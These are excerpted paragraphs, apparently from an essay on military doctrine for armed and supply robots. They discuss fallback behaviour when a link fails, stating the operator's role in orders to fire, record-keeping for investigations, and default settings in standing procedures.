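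Units need more specific rules for fallback behaviour than the American directive on autonomous weapons provides. The directive sets a design rule for weapons that can't finish an attack as intended, but it gives a lieutenant no guidance on whether a supply robot should stop or continue during a particular mission. Young and Winstead describe the robotics platoon's posts and control lines in detail but don't mention fallback behaviour or records. The platoon may have had procedures for both, but a unit that copied only the published arrangement would have to write its own.

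An order authorizing a robot to fire should specify the operator's role as well as the target. "Engage armed vehicles" could mean that the operator approves each shot, that the operator can veto it, or that the robot fires by itself. Soldiers may misunderstand which applies if the order omits this. The order should also specify whether the operator's role changes if the link to the robot fails.

Record-keeping has the least basis in existing orders of any part of the proposed doctrine, although Devitt's advance control directives would require a robot to keep records. In an investigation, the images the operator saw matter as much as the robot's own data, because they show what she could have known. Someone other than the operator should hold the records, because the operator has an interest in what they contain.

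An order with six items for each of four robots would have 24 entries, which may be too many to write under fire. Most could go into a unit's standing procedures, so that the order only has to mention exceptions. For example, every robot might stop and hold fire without a link unless the order specifies otherwise. A default that suits a quiet track could stay in force on a road full of evacuation vehicles, so the supervisor should read the settings back before each mission, as soldiers already do with important radio messages. If the lieutenant changes a setting later, the unit should record the time and his name.
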